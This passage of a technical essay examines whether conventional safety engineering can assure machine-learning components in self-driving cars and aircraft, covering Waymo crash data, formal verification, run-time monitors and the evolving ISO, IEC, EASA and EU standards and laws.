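Most criticism concerns the human baseline. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's new, sensor-equipped cars are being compared with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Critics say the result may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This is a serious objection to the claim that software drives better than people, but it matters less to pedestrians, whose risk depends on the cars and drivers actually on the road.

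The correction for unreported crashes is a smaller problem. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The whole difference would disappear only if Waymo's estimate of the human rate were more than five times the true rate.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. A human-driven car always has someone inside who can be hurt, so Waymo's injury count is also lower partly because its cars carry fewer people. This cannot explain the result for pedestrians, who are outside the car, so that result is the stronger evidence.

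The estimated reduction also depends on the city. In data through the end of 2025, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, close to its later rate for all five cities. But human drivers in Phoenix had only 1.98, so Waymo's rate was about 70% lower. Much of the difference between cities comes from differences in the human drivers' crash rates.

Outside researchers have found similar results on fewer miles. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, however, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that the cars are safer at a limited scale, but he warned, according to Infobae,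 that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Recalls, updates and new cities

A system with a low average failure rate can still fail repeatedly in a specific situation. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same awkwardly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other, and the company recalled its software two months later. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake, so the collisions should not be counted as independent failures.

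In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo issued a recall that December. By then the Austin school district had reported more violations, some after an update meant to prevent them. An illegal pass that injures nobody does not appear in injury statistics, however dangerous it is for the children getting off the bus. According to Infobae, Koopman thinks companies can use aggregate safety figures as publicity that plays down unusual cases like these.

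Waymo found another weakness, in how its cars handle construction sites, before it led to a reported crash in Phoenix. In May 2026 it paused its freeway service there and in other cities to work on the problem. Waymo's published crash reductions are relative to human drivers on surface streets, so they are not evidence about its safety on freeways.

Software updates make it unclear how many of the 271 million miles still count, because those miles span several years and many versions. Strictly, engineers should restart the count with each version, as Butler and Finelli's testers would have to after each correction. This is feasible for common harms. Waymo could show that a new version causes fewer serious crashes than human drivers if it drove about 14 million miles without a serious crash, and the fleet covers that distance in less than a month. To show the same for deaths, the version would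 have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, so Waymo would have to leave it unchanged for about 16 months.

Engineers can argue that most miles driven before an update still count as evidence because the update changes little, but tests on old recordings cannot confirm this for rare situations missing from the recordings.

New surroundings cause a similar problem. Waymo had driven only 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by March 2026. At the average human rate for the five cities, drivers would have had about one serious crash over that distance, so even a perfect local record would prove very little. The company plans to enter Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. Its record in Phoenix is a good reason to expect its cars to stop for pedestrians in both cities, but it has little bearing on how they will perform in a Canadian winter.

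### Formal proof of what a network will do

A proof would avoid the statistical limit because it covers every input. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, an experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had computed a table of the best advice for each situation, but it took up more than two gigabytes, so they trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, and outputs one of five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

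Katz and colleagues (2017) used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. One property was that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict. Each network has 300 internal units, and each unit either passes on the number it receives or outputs zero. Once the program fixes which units do which, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard algorithm can check whether any input violates the property. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try one by one, but the program can rule out most of them in large groups. Reluplex also showed that one of the tested properties was false by finding an input that violated it, which testers could have missed for years.

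The proof was possible because the networks were tiny and because their inputs were physical quantities, which let engineers express "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers.

Researchers discuss size more than any other obstacle. Bensalem and colleagues explained in 2023 that existing verification methods limit either the number of units in the network or the number of input values that can vary. Verification is already difficult for conventional programs of several thousand lines, and they think it unlikely to scale to networks with millions or billions of units. Better algorithms may raise this limit.

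The other obstacle, which even unlimited computing power would not remove, is that engineers would have to define a pedestrian in pixels to prove that a detector finds every pedestrian. They can prove more modest properties, such as that no tiny change to a given image alters the network's output. This is useful against adversarial attacks, but it covers only images nearly identical to those engineers already have, which excludes a pedestrian in an unfamiliar costume. Formal proof is therefore most promising for learned components with a few measurable inputs, and it may be more useful for an autonomous car's decisions than for its perception.

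### Statistical guarantees and their assumptions

Statisticians can also bound a network's error rate from its test results without knowing anything about how the network works. One standard bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, applies to n independent test examples from the same distribution as the inputs in use. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)

The margin added to SMIRK's measured rates depends on what counts as an independent example. Its independent test used 208,884 images, but they show three human figures in 616 scenarios each, and images from one scenario are nearly identical, so they are not independent. Counting every image as an example would give a margin of less than 0.3 percentage points. If each scenario counts as one example, n is 1,848 and the margin grows to almost 3 points. If the question is how SMIRK would perform on a new person,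 n is arguably 3, and the bound is useless.

In conformal prediction, a newer family of methods, the network gives a set of possible labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", instead of a single label. Developers use a separate batch of examples to make the sets just large enough to guarantee that they contain the correct label at least, say, 99% of the time. A planner that receives "pedestrian or cyclist" can slow down for either.

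The guarantee holds on average over all inputs, so the sets could be almost always right on clear days but usually wrong in fog. It also holds only if new inputs come from the same source as the examples. With n examples, developers cannot guarantee an error rate below about 1/n unless the system sometimes lists every label. They would need about a billion examples to guarantee a rate of one in a billion, so the original limit still applies.

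The National Academies committee states that guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions that do not hold in real use. Bensalem and colleagues agree that existing work cannot achieve provable guarantees for learned systems, but they consider statistical guarantees the right goal. They propose to bound the errors of each learned component, then use simulation to calculate how those errors affect the whole system. The bounds would be valid for rates such as one in a thousand, and the rest of the design would have to reduce the failure rate by the remaining factor of a million.

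Butler and Finelli saw only two options for software, which were to accept a failure rate that tests can demonstrate or to give up on demonstrating the rate by experiment. Engineers can accept a testable rate for the learned component alone if an independent safety channel provides the rest of the required reliability, provided that the two do not fail in the same situations, such as on the same pedestrian.

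## Can conventional safeguards contain a learned component?

If an independent safety channel catches nearly all of a learned component's dangerous errors, engineers can keep their existing methods, because the component no longer has to be reliable enough by itself. The usual design has a learned controller that performs the task, a conventional controller that can bring the system to a safe state, and a run-time monitor that switches to the conventional controller when the system is about to cross a limit. Rueß and Burton call this a "Simplex" architecture. Engineers develop everything except the learned controller by traditional methods. The Therac-20's interlocks gave patients similar protection against faulty software.

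### One control cycle in a guarded aircraft

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that either a pilot or an AI system can fly. Suppose a learned controller is flying it towards a geofence, the boundary of the airspace it may use. Many times a minute, the system goes through these steps:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, which consists of a roll rate and a load factor (the g-force on the aircraft).
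2. The monitor reads the aircraft's position, altitude, speed and attitude.
3. Using a simplified model of the aircraft's motion, the monitor calculates what would happen if the aircraft started its backup manoeuvre now. The manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn away from the boundary.
4. The monitor finds h, the smallest margin to any limit during that turn. If the turn would cross a limit, h is negative.
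5. The aircraft carries out a blend of the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × proposed command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is negative

The constant β sets how early the monitor intervenes. If β is 1, the backup command makes up less than 1% of the blend when h is 5, 37% when h is 1, and all of it when h is 0. A basic Simplex design would leave the learned controller in full control until the limit and then switch abruptly to the backup.

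The radius of the backup turn is v² / (g tan φ), where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary must start turning a little further away than that, since it also needs time to roll into the bank.

The guarantee carries over from one cycle to the next because, if the aircraft could complete a safe turn in the last cycle, the blended command leaves it able to complete one in this cycle. The argument depends on the model of the aircraft and on the position readings, but not on how the learned controller works, so engineers could retrain the controller without verifying the monitor again.

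### Results from two tested designs

Singletary and colleagues tested the monitor on five flights in September 2024. A human pilot stood in for the learned controller and deliberately tried to break the limits. In 14 tests with various combinations of limits, the aircraft never crossed the geofence or left its permitted altitude range. They count all 14 as successes, although the g-force sometimes exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real aircraft responded in more complex ways than the model did.

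The monitor also reduced performance somewhat. It began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which kept the pilot out of airspace that was safe to use. When the pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control passed between pilot and monitor. A stronger intervention would reduce the bouncing but leave the pilot with less control. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, which the monitor had no rule against. Singletary and colleagues do not give a rate of unnecessary interventions. Singletary also runs a company that develops such monitors. Fourteen tests are too few to establish a low failure rate, so confidence in the design has to come mainly from the mathematical argument.

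*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tests a different safeguard on the kind of collision avoidance system that Katz and colleagues analysed with Reluplex. In these systems, a small neural network replaces a table of advice too large for an aircraft's computer, which may have only 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers compare the network's output with every entry and store the entries it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

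The best networks had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 units each and reproduced at least 97% of the entries. With the corrections added, the system gave the right advice at every point in the original table. It took up almost a thousand times less space than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times less for vertical ones. The corrections fix the network's false alarms as well as its missed dangers, so this safeguard does not reduce one by increasing the other.

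Christensen and colleagues used simplified, open-source versions of the system, and the tables for the full versions are up to 10,000 times larger. The guarantee also covers only the points in the table, while real aircraft fly between them. An earlier design used formal verification to cover the regions between points, but only for fixed speeds and a single value of the time to closest approach. A more basic limit is that the method needs a complete table of right answers, which engineers do not have for pedestrian detection.

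### What dependence does to the failure rate

Suppose the learned channel fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the failure, the system fails

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour

or once in 10 million hours. Now suppose that a tenth of the learned channel's failures happen in situations that also defeat the monitor. The rate becomes

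10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

or about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Making the monitor perfect in all other situations would hardly help, because the shared failures account for about 99% of the total.

Shared failures are likely when both channels have to detect the same thing. If two pedestrian detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, and every pedestrian is equally difficult to detect, both detectors will miss one pedestrian in 10,000, provided that neither's result influences the other's. But if all the misses occur among the 2% of pedestrians who are hard to see, perhaps because of fog or dark clothing, and each detector misses half of those, both will miss one pedestrian in 200, even if their results on each hard case are still independent. Different training data or a different network design would not give the detector a clearer view through fog. A different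 type of sensor might help, if fog affects it less.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that engineers cannot validate the assumption that two channels fail independently. With the numbers above, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 3,000 failures of the learned channel, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that would take about 30 million hours. Testers could create failures in a simulator, but the real failures that defeat both channels may be ones nobody thought to simulate.

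The aircraft monitor largely avoids this problem. It identifies a dangerous command by where the aircraft would go, so testers can give it any command, as the pilot did. Engineers can also analyse the few things that the controller and the monitor share. The most important is probably the navigation system, because a wrong position could cause errors in both at once.

### Why perception is hard to monitor

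To catch a neural network's failure to detect a pedestrian, a monitor would have to find the pedestrian independently. If a simple program could do this reliably, engineers would use it instead of the network.

A simpler monitor could brake for any solid object in the car's path without recognising what it is. SMIRK's radar already detects objects this way, but the car should not brake for all of them, so it also has a trained detector. Rueß and Burton mention that manhole covers can cause false radar reflections, and a car that braked hard for them would endanger the driver behind it.

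Whether a crude monitor is acceptable depends on how harmful a false alarm is. A warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 centimetres. If it stops whenever a laser scanner detects anything within half a metre, a false alarm delays it by a few seconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop even if it brakes four times as hard, so its monitor must act on objects much further away, and each false alarm is more dangerous.

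Developers can also train a second model to judge whether the first is reliable. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check is one such monitor. It reduced false alarms but made the system miss more pedestrians. These monitors also need their own training data and can fail on people not represented in it, as SMIRK's did on the construction worker.

Rueß and Burton describe a related weakness in monitors that measure how far a new image is from the training images. Such a monitor reports no uncertainty for a training image, even if the network gets that image wrong.

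### Detecting the edge of the operational domain

A system can also stay safe by operating only where its learned components are known to work, but it must then detect when it is leaving this operational domain. The National Academies committee considers a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daylight and in good weather. Ordinary software can check whether the car is on a freeway by comparing its GPS position with a map, but detecting fog or rain may require computer vision. A domain detector that relies on a trained component is subject to that component's errors.

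These errors can coincide with the ones the domain detector is meant to prevent. Herd and colleagues found that a pedestrian detector can perform much worse in fog, and a car that does not recognise the fog will keep driving in it.

To train a domain detector, developers collect examples of the ways a car could leave its domain and teach a classifier to separate them from normal conditions. They then choose how sensitive to make it. The committee wants it to catch essentially every departure with an acceptable number of false alarms, which is difficult because departures are rare. Suppose the car leaves its domain once in 1,000 hours and the detector checks once a minute. If one check in 1,000 raises a false alarm, there will be about 60 false alarms for every real departure. If the car pulls over at every alarm, nearly all of its emergency stops will be unnecessary, and some will be on the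 hard shoulder of a freeway.

The committee recommends that a separate team collect the test data for the domain detector. The tests are then more likely to include conditions the developers forgot. But, as with training data, nobody can confirm before the car is in service that the examples represent the conditions it will meet.

Engineers can make false alarms less disruptive by making the response less drastic. The committee suggests that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, and that at night it could turn up its headlights. If the object is unfamiliar and looks able to move, the car should keep well clear. Rueß and Burton suggest that an emergency braking system with an uncertain estimate of another car's position should gather more sensor data before acting. These precautions are sensible, but they work only when the system can detect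 its own uncertainty. SMIRK's detector gives a confidence score to each box it draws, so a pedestrian it misses completely may have no box and therefore no score.

### Containing AI or making it trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the "dependability" perspective. Classical assurance requires engineers to understand almost completely how critical components behave, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for AI. They therefore want engineers to trust the AI as little as possible and to guard it with a hierarchy of simpler systems, some of them conventional and thoroughly verified. An aircraft that must stay inside a geofence can have such a guard, while a self-driving car is harder to protect because its guard has to perceive the road.

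In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby extend the argument to AI more generally. They would treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside while the system runs. They think engineers should concentrate on using AI safely, because attempts to make the AI itself trustworthy usually provide "little credible assurance". They concede that a guard for perception may need AI, and they want such AI-based checkers to differ from the systems they monitor and to be demonstrably more reliable.

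This concession weakens the case for containment. If the guard is also a trained network, someone has to show that it is reliable, and testers face the same limits they faced with the original component. The guard could still be easier to assure if its task is easier. For instance, a network that only has to tell a clear road from a blocked one may need less varied training data than one that has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian.

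Rueß and Burton are more pessimistic. They discuss four ways to fit AI into existing standards: using the Simplex design, restricting what the AI may do, collecting so many driving scenarios that the road becomes a "digital rail", and giving up on AI and returning to conventional control. They judge that the strategy behind all four suits only a "rather small class" of automated systems with some machine learning added. They say it is not future-proof and does not support autonomy or self-learning, which they regard as the key concepts of AI.

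Self-learning is a poor reason for this pessimism when the limits are physical. A geofence monitor works the same way after the controller has learned something new, and Rueß and Burton themselves say that run-time monitors, which they call essential, do not need to be adapted to learned components. Autonomy in open surroundings is a better reason, because a monitor cannot enforce a limit that nobody has defined, and they point out that engineers still know very little about how to work out which driving situations are safe.

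The two pairs of researchers therefore disagree more about how many useful systems monitors can protect than about what monitors can do, and neither pair has counted those systems. The number also depends on what manufacturers choose to build, because they can make a system easier to contain by limiting its speed or where it operates.

### Which functions engineers can contain

York's division between a system's world model and its decisions helps to distinguish the cases where conventional safeguards can contain a learned component from those where they can't. A conventional monitor can check a decision against a measured position or speed. It can also check a driving decision against the positions of other cars, such as by enforcing a minimum following distance, but it will not prevent a collision with a car that the perception system has not detected.

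| Function of the learned component | Can a conventional safeguard contain it? | What this means for existing methods |
|---|---|---|
| Flying within limits on position, altitude and g-force | Yes, if the aircraft model and navigation are accurate enough | Largely adequate, at some cost in performance |
| Reproducing a complete table of correct answers | Yes, at every point in the table | Adequate for that function, because the table is a specification |
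| Moving a slow machine that can stop safely | Usually, with a simple sensor | Adequate if people accept unnecessary stops |
| Choosing how a car drives among other road users | Partly, because the monitor relies on the car's perception | Adequate for checking the decision, but not the perception behind it |
| Detecting pedestrians at speed, or recognising fog | Not by a simple monitor | Inadequate without new evidence about learned perception |

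A safeguard also needs a safe response. The aircraft can turn back into its permitted airspace, but a robotaxi may have no action that is safe in every situation. The Cruise car was carrying out a safety measure when it dragged the pedestrian. A simple monitor that held the car still after any impact would probably have prevented the dragging, without having to recognise a person or tell a frontal collision from a side one. However, it would also leave more robotaxis stranded after minor bumps.

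This example suggests that engineers can contain more of a self-driving car's behaviour than its dependence on perception implies. Rules about speed, impacts and mapped areas can remove whole classes of accident, which leaves fewer hazards for the learned components to handle. For the remaining hazards, such as a pedestrian whom no sensor channel recognises in time, the claim that existing methods are adequate depends on evidence about the learned perception.

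## How standards and regulators have responded

Manufacturers who need evidence about learned perception usually start with the standards, because assessors and regulators often accept compliance with a standard as a sign of careful engineering. The standards also show what the profession has agreed on, since committees drawn largely from industry write them. A committee can extend its existing rules to machine learning by adding requirements for data and training. It can avoid the problem by keeping learned components out of safety functions, or by allowing them only with a conventional safeguard. Or it can replace the rules and accept a different kind of evidence.

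### What the older standards allow

The current edition of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, dates from 2010, about two years before neural networks became good at recognising objects. Its tables grade software techniques for each safety integrity level. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an engineering blog from the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard does not recommend AI at levels 2 to 4 and gives no recommendation for or against it at level 1. This falls short of a ban, and another part of the standard describes AI as an efficient support for "supervisory actions" in separate channels. The committee seems to have been thinking of AI that oversees a machine, rather than a trained detector that performs the safety function itself.

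The same blog reported that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, did not mention AI, although car makers were already using AI widely. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how much of the standard engineers could still apply when using machine learning. The standard's part on software lists 75 techniques, 34 for individual software units and 41 for the architecture that connects them. Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside units, and assessed each of the 34 unit techniques.

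Engineers can use some of the 34 techniques unchanged. Most of these treat the unit as a closed box, for example by testing it with values at the edge of the permitted range. Fault injection also carries over, because testers can break a network's connections or randomly change its parameters to see what happens. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together. Roughly 14, or about 40%, do not apply at all. One is a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes, which has no counterpart in a trained network.

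The 40% figure is a poor measure of how much safety is lost because it gives every technique the same weight. It counts a naming rule that no longer applies the same as the loss of review, though the first has no effect on a network's safety and the second greatly reduces it. More worryingly, most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong to the lower integrity levels, so the standard gives engineers the least help where the risk is greatest.

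Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state the purpose of each technique and leave the details open. For example, the naming rule exists to make a program clear to reviewers, so the standard could instead require any accepted way of increasing clarity. This would remove a bias towards conventional programming languages, but it would help with neural networks only once there is an accepted way of making them clear.

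Salay and colleagues also thought the standard should stop requiring a complete specification for functions that nobody can fully specify. People learn categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and rules can only partly define them. Engineers can still write partial rules, such as that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, and discard any detection that breaks them. Where a function can be fully specified, the standard could require ordinary programming. Salay and colleagues advised against "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands, because ISO 26262 assumes a stable arrangement of components and retraining can change whatever structure such a network has.

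Two of the three researchers then adapted the standard's software part requirement by requirement in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), and proposed new requirements where they found gaps. Their proposal extends the standard and makes only one real replacement. For some components, a partial specification and requirements on data would replace a complete specification.

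### Harm with a fault and harm without one

ISO 26262 covers harm caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a program that departs from its specification. Salay and colleagues pointed out that drivers can come to trust an automatic system too much and stop paying attention, which is dangerous even if nothing malfunctions. They recommended a broader definition of "hazard". ISO instead kept the definition and published a companion standard.

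The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the harm a system can cause while working as its designers intended. The cause may be a gap in the specification, a performance limit or foreseeable misuse. Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios, for example by adding a sensor or restricting where the car may drive. They also use simulation and road tests to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

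ISO added a third document in 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Its topics include how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems, a reference life cycle for developing them, and classes of AI error sorted by root cause and by effect on safety. The American non-profit UL Standards & Engagement publishes UL 4600, a standard that requires the developer of an autonomous product with no human driver to present a safety case for the whole product.

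A driverless car that injures a construction worker can illustrate what each document adds.

| Document | What goes wrong | What engineers have to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A damaged cable interrupts the camera image, so the car does not brake | Detect the fault and bring the car to a safe state |
| ISO 21448 | The camera works, but low sun hides the worker | Find the conditions that cause such errors, then improve the design or restrict its use |
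| ISO/PAS 8800 | The worker is clearly visible, but the training images showed nobody in work clothes | Set requirements for data and training, check the model against them and monitor it in use |
| UL 4600 | The car detects the worker but brakes too late, then drives on with him underneath | Argue from evidence that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, including after a collision |

The standards overlap more than the table shows. ISO 21448 also covers a detector that misses people in work clothes, because that is a performance limitation, and the standard includes an annex on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers a more detailed way to trace the error to the data. A careful hazard analysis under ISO 21448 might also identify the danger of driving on after a collision, but UL 4600 requires the developer to account for the duties that a driver used to perform.

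The first three documents extend one another. UL 4600 instead prescribes what a safety case must address and lets the developer choose the methods, without the long lists of techniques in ISO 26262. This flexibility suits a fast-changing technology, but it also means that a complete safety case may still describe an unsafe car, and the standard warns that conformance does not guarantee safety. Assessors can check whether the developer has considered every required topic, but they must judge for themselves whether the evidence on each is strong enough. York's AMLAS guidance also leaves that decision open.

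In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Safety Systems* (2025), Padma Iyenghar, a safety consultant who sits on a German standards committee for AI, argues that the road-vehicle documents still have gaps. She says that ISO 26262 lacks phases for preparing data, training a model and deploying it, and that ISO/PAS 8800, which she cites in draft, does not cover a model's full life cycle. She and two colleagues defined the three missing phases and matched test methods to each. Their recommendations cover only levels A and B, the lower half of the automotive scale, and leave the higher levels for future work, though an emergency brake that can endanger life may well need one of them.

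ISO is continuing with the same approach. ISO/PAS 8800 is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a series of full standards to be called ISO 8800. ISO's entry for the second part, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, describes general requirements for any kind of AI in a production vehicle, which later parts will refine for particular methods such as machine learning.

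### Three classes of AI and four levels of use

Outside the car industry, the main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a non-binding technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes machine learning as following "a different development paradigm to that of non-AI systems", driven less by specifications and more by data. But "paradigm" here refers to how developers build a component, and the report keeps the existing concepts of risk reduction for judging safety.

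The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I.** Engineers can develop and review the component with existing safety standards.
- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III.** Engineers cannot use existing standards, and nobody knows of additional methods that would be sufficient.

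Parts of a single component can belong to different classes. The ordinary code that runs a neural network can be Class I, while the trained model is more likely to be Class II or III.

The report also grades how the AI is used. The examples in this table apply its levels to a car with an automatic emergency brake.

| Level of use | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A trained detector decides when to brake |
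| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model checks whether the camera lens is dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | A model helps engineers write the braking code |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner avoids crowded streets, so the brake has to act less often |
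| D | Separated so well that it has no effect on the safety function | A voice assistant runs on an isolated computer |

The classification assumes that a model at levels A to C stops learning before it goes into service. It allows for learning in service only at level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

An engineer has to decide whether a pedestrian detector belongs in Class II or Class III before using the table, and this decision is difficult. The detector belongs in Class II if additional requirements and tests can reduce the risk enough, which critics of existing methods doubt. The answer can change over time, because a new verification method could move a component from Class III to Class II even if the component itself does not change.

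ISO and IEC are now turning the advice into requirements in the TS 22440 series. *Artificial intelligence*, a page by the German standards body DIN on the first part, describes a document to be used with existing functional safety standards, so it will extend them. Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the committee's direction in a message to other safety engineers, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025). He wrote that some people feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. He wanted them to manage their requirements, track versions and prove that the concept is valid.

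The next edition of IEC 61508 will depend on the TS 22440 series. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class I software, and also Class II software if developers meet the additional requirements of TS 22440. It does not cover Class III software, though the standard's integrity levels can still apply to the hardware that runs it. IEC says voting on the second part of the new edition closes on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association, in *Standards Development*, expects the edition in early 2027. TS 22440 may take longer. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists its third part, which contains worked examples, as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026. Until both are available, manufacturers have the 2010 edition, which mentions AI briefly, and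 a report that contains no requirements.

### Aviation

Aircraft makers need a regulator's approval before a design enters service, and they usually get it by following a standard the regulator has accepted. In 2019 two bodies that write such standards, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, formed a joint committee on AI, which began by looking for gaps in the existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents the result as an analysis of how and why engineers cannot reliably use those standards for AI. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reported the conclusion that the industry will need new ways to show compliance.

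This is the clearest admission by any of these committees that existing methods fall short. Yet the committee responded by drafting a development standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September of that year. The committee's August 2025 slides, published by SAE International (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE has listed 31 December 2026.

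The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 for learned systems that assist a pilot or share tasks with one, and left more autonomous systems for later. Applicants follow a W-shaped process, which adds a second V to the V-model to cover data management and training, and they must freeze the model before approval. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on its first proposed rules for AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap treats AI that has finished learning and AI that keeps learning in service as separate problems. The FAA plans to introduce AI step by step and to work within its existing approval system where it can.

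Aircraft engineers can also avoid part of the problem because the aircraft software standard DO-178C lets them protect against a function's failures with an independent safety monitor. The wording of this rule has not changed since 1992. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter, Nick Tudor, who co-founded a company that sells tools for developing such monitors, argues that autonomous drones should be approved this way. An untrusted AI could fly the drone while a monitor built to aviation standards checks for a low battery, lost communications or a departure from the planned route. Such a monitor could not make up for a drone's failure to recognise people on the ground, just as it could not make up for a car's failure to detect pedestrians.

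EASA has not relaxed its numerical targets to accommodate new technology. Tudor reports that EASA's recent guidance tightens the limits for the riskier categories of small drone, allowing a catastrophic failure condition no more than once in 10 million flight hours, or once in 100 million for the riskiest. The limit for airliners is stricter still, at once in a billion flight hours. EASA also warns that manufacturers may not have precise failure rates for drone components, and expects them to account for that uncertainty in their calculations.

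### European law

Two European laws will affect learned safety components in many other industries. One of them, the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive in January 2027. Marea de Koning, who studied automated off-road machines at the University of Tampere, explains in the Safety-Critical Systems Club newsletter that software will count as a safety component if it performs a safety function and a company sells it separately. If such a component uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour", an outside body must assess it, so the manufacturer cannot simply declare that it complies.

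Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems include safety components of products that already need an outside assessment under listed EU laws. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, control the quality of the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act applies to cars and aircraft mainly through the laws that already govern them. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

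Both laws add duties on top of ordinary product safety law and leave most technical details to standards. The European Commission proposed the postponement partly because those standards were not ready. A manufacturer could therefore know that its training data must be of suitable quality long before there is an agreed way to demonstrate it.

### Normal development or repairs to a failing method?

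Nearly all these documents keep the sequence from hazards to requirements to evidence, and add duties on data, training and monitoring. Where committees saw no way to extend the old rules, they mostly narrowed the scope. TR 5469 allows a system to keep learning in service only where the learning cannot affect safety, the draft of IEC 61508 excludes Class III software, and EASA's first guidance excludes the most autonomous systems.

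People who see this as normal development can compare it to the arrival of software, when engineers added techniques to prevent design mistakes, as they are now doing for mistakes in data and training. Salay and colleagues also found that existing failure analysis still applies, because a badly trained component, like a badly written program, fails by giving a wrong output for some input. If they are right, engineers do not have to redefine "failure", a change that would be one sign of a paradigm shift in Kuhn's sense.

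A critic could see this history as a series of repairs. A car maker may now need four documents to cover one braking system that uses machine learning in a driverless car, and the later three each address harm that the first left out. Kuhn described a similar accumulation of corrections in astronomy before Copernicus. Engineers also have the least guidance for the highest integrity levels and the most autonomous systems, where a method for showing safety would be most valuable.

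The survival of the hazard-based process is weak evidence for either reading. Committees work by consensus and revise standards slowly, and a car maker that already follows ISO 26262 will want any new document to fit it, so the committees would probably have kept the old process for some years even if it were failing. The omissions are not evidence of failure either, since a standard that leaves out Class III software is not presented as working for it. The omissions do have a drawback, however. Kindermann expects that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI when it would have prevented an accident.

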